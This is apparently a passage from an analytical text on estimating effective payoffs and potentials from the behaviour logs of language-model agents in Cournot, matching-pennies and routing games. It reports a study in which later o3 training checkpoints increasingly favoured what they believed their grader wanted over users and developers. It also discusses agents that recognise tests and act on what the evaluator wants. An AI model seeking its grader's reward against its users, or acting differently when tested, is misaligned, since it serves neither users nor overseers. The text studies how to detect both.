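Yao and colleagues gave language-model agents known payoffs and tried to infer how the agents' effective payoffs changed from round to round. In one of their Cournot games, two copies of Gemini Pro each chose a quantity, and agent 1 earned x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Each produces 5 at the Nash equilibrium, but their total payoff is highest when each produces 3.75.

In the fitted model, θ is agent 1's concern for the other's payoff and γ is its reluctance to choose a different quantity. If agent 1 is maximising these effective payoffs, then

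15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

Each round gives one equation in two unknown weights. The table shows which weights fit four rounds that Yao and colleagues report from several experiments.

| Situation | x₁ | x₂ | Weights that fit | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 first cuts its quantity | 4 | 5 | θ = 0.4 + 0.2γ | θ = 0.4 |
| Both agents cooperate | 3.75 | 3.75 | θ = 1, any γ | θ = 1 |
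| The researchers make agent 2 defect | 5 | 5.625 | γ = 1 + 9θ | θ = 0, γ = 1 |
| The game is about to end | 4.5 | 3.75 | θ = 0.6 − 0.2γ | θ = 0.6 |

The equation determines θ only when both quantities are equal. Yao and colleagues conclude that, after the defection, agent 1 has lost all concern for agent 2 and is punishing it. But θ = 0.5 and γ = 5.5 fit that round equally well, and would mean that agent 1 still cares about agent 2 and strongly prefers to match its quantity. The researchers chose between such explanations partly by reading the models' written reasoning.

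In the next round, agent 2 cuts its quantity to 2.5, and agent 1 returns to 3.75. The reported weights, θ = 1 and γ = 0, satisfy the equation if agent 1 expects agent 2 to return to 3.75, but not if agent 1 is responding to 2.5. As with the two explanations of matching pennies, the inferred payoffs depend on what the observer thinks the agent expected.

Yao and colleagues also propose a formula for how θ changes. It multiplies the share of rounds remaining by one factor that falls when the other agent produces more than the cooperative quantity, and by another that is low if an agent can't see the others' individual choices. Taken literally, the formula can't give a θ above the share of rounds remaining, so it can't produce the estimate of 1 in the fifth round of the cooperative game. The experiments show that the agents weren't simply maximising their single-round payoffs, but don't establish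 exactly which payoffs replaced them.

The agents' behavior also depended on how the researchers presented the game. In a Cournot game, an agent's payoff depends on the others only through their total quantity, so seeing the total should be enough. But when the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and no longer cooperated. An observer estimating effective payoffs would therefore get different answers for two versions of what a theorist would call the same game. Yao and colleagues also cite three earlier studies, one on routing games, in which standard language models behaved more like random choosers than strategic ones.

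Agents may also change how they choose as they gain experience. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared people with "self-evolving" language agents, which store and reuse lessons from earlier games. Both groups played versions of Four in a Row and Othello, and a game about trapping a cat. Each game has a tempting but short-sighted move. In Othello, for instance, beginners often flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

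The researchers knew the rules and rated each possible move with search programs or other scores, so they could measure how often a player avoided these traps. People progressed fairly steadily from short-sighted moves towards better ones. The agents often improved only briefly and unevenly.

These games show two problems with estimating payoffs, though they don't test for a potential. If an agent always flips the most discs, the payoffs that best describe its choices would reward flipping discs, even though the agent may be trying to win but playing badly. Methods such as DIML also assume a learning rule with fixed parameters, which poorly describes an agent whose improvements come and go.

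### A potential for one model's outputs

Song and colleagues fitted a potential in their reversibility tests. It assigns a number to each state a language model can produce, and in their convention the model tends to move to states with lower numbers.

Song and colleagues also tried three other tasks with a larger version of Qwen2.5. The correlations between the fitted potential and the transition ratios were 0.58, 0.79 and 0.84, but the two highest were calculated from only 15 and 7 pairs of states. On the original word task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words in 20,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline", which left too few states to form more than a handful of loops to test.

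For the agent that fits formulas to data, the researchers also looked for an explicit rule that predicts a formula's potential from features such as its complexity. About 70% of the agent's frequent transitions went to a formula with a lower predicted potential, and 26% to one with a higher predicted potential. Formulas with a lower potential did not necessarily fit the data better, so the potential describes the models' tendencies and may differ from the goal of the task.

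This potential differs from the one in a potential game, where a single function tracks the gains of every agent. With only one agent, such a function always exists, because the agent's own payoff function is an exact potential. Finding a potential for a single model's outputs can help show whether its transitions are reversible, but it can't show whether one function could track both the model's gains and another agent's.

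A potential can describe each agent's responses separately even when the game has none. In matching pennies, if agent 2 always plays A, agent 1's logit responses are reversible and a potential describes them perfectly. The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 always plays A. But when both agents can change their actions, their gains around the loop sum to 8, so no potential exists. Song and colleagues' formula-fitting agent combines several language models, but they all revise a shared collection of formulas, and the analysis doesn't give each model its own payoffs.

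### Whose incentives does behaviour show?

Effective payoffs describe an agent's choices, which several parties may have shaped. For example, a seller sets a minimum price, a software company writes the repricing rule, and a developer trains the model. Payoffs inferred from the log may therefore combine the interests of all three.

The simulated drivers show that a single log can contain more than one game. The drivers choose routes, while each driver's designer chooses its learning rate, which Carissimo and colleagues treat as a second game. Average costs are lowest when every driver has a learning rate of about 0.6, yet a designer whose rivals all use 0.6 does best by choosing about 0.01. They find no learning rate that every designer would want to keep if all the others used it. The route choices form a congestion game with an exact potential, but an observer can't infer from this whether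 the designers' game has one.

An opponent can also shape an agent's choices. In the price-matching example, firm 2's high price reflects firm 1's choice of algorithm as much as firm 2's own interests. Hartline describes a related result for no-regret learners, the agents in the auction studies. If a learner guarantees only that it does about as well as its best fixed action, an opponent can sometimes manipulate it and earn more than by committing to a strategy against a rational player. The learner's low regret constrains its payoffs, but it may still play in the way that suits the opponent.

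Training may also give language models incentives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions tended more toward what they had been taught the grader wanted.

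This could lead an observer to find a potential that has little to do with the users' interests. Suppose two people have opposed interests, as in matching pennies, and each asks a language model to act for them. If both models instead choose whatever they expect a grader to reward, such as reaching an agreement, they will both try to match. The observer would correctly find that the agents' effective payoffs have an exact potential, but would be wrong to conclude that the users' interests do.

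The solution is to separate the parties' interests and see which ones the choices follow. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving the models contrasting beliefs. An observer with less access could change the user's instructions while keeping the operator's the same, then do the reverse. If only one of these changes shifts the agent's log-odds, that party's instructions are affecting its choices. If neither does, the incentives may come from training, or the agent may have misunderstood the instructions.

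### Updates, prompts and awareness of testing

A developer may replace the model behind an agent partway through a record. Suppose two logit responders with β = 1 play the coordination game, and halfway through, an update makes agent 2 prefer to differ from agent 1. Agent 2 matches agent 1 73% of the time before the update and 27% afterwards. If the observer combines equal numbers of choices from both halves, agent 2 appears to ignore agent 1, while agent 1 still tries to match agent 2. The combined record looks like a game with one-way influence, which has no exact potential. The actual game had an exact potential before the update and no potential of any kind after it.

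An observer who knows the date of the update can solve this problem by analysing each half separately. Without the date, the observer could look for a sudden change in behaviour, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol stations, but this might also be a move in a repeated game, such as the start of a price war. Assad and colleagues could also use adoption by a station's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from the station's own reasons for adopting it.

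Changing the prompt can affect agents' behaviour as much as changing the model. When Yao and colleagues didn't tell the agents in the prompt how many rounds there would be, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and their behaviour became unstable and depended heavily on the model. An estimate made under one prompt may therefore not apply under another, even if both include the same payoff formula.

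Tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. An agent that recognises a script or an unusual bonus as part of an evaluation may act on what it thinks the evaluator wants. This is a particular concern for models that favour their grader. The earlier experiment that replaced a live partner with a recording used GPT-2, so it provides little evidence about whether current models would respond to a script as they would to another agent.

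An observer can check for this by comparing the choices an agent makes when tested against the script with its choices in the same situations in the ordinary log. The comparison needs a lot of data. With 100 choices from the test and 100 from the log, an observer would detect a change from picking an action 73% of the time in ordinary play to 84% in the test only about half the time. If the test includes actions that the other agents never take in ordinary play, the log has no choices to compare with the agent's responses to them.
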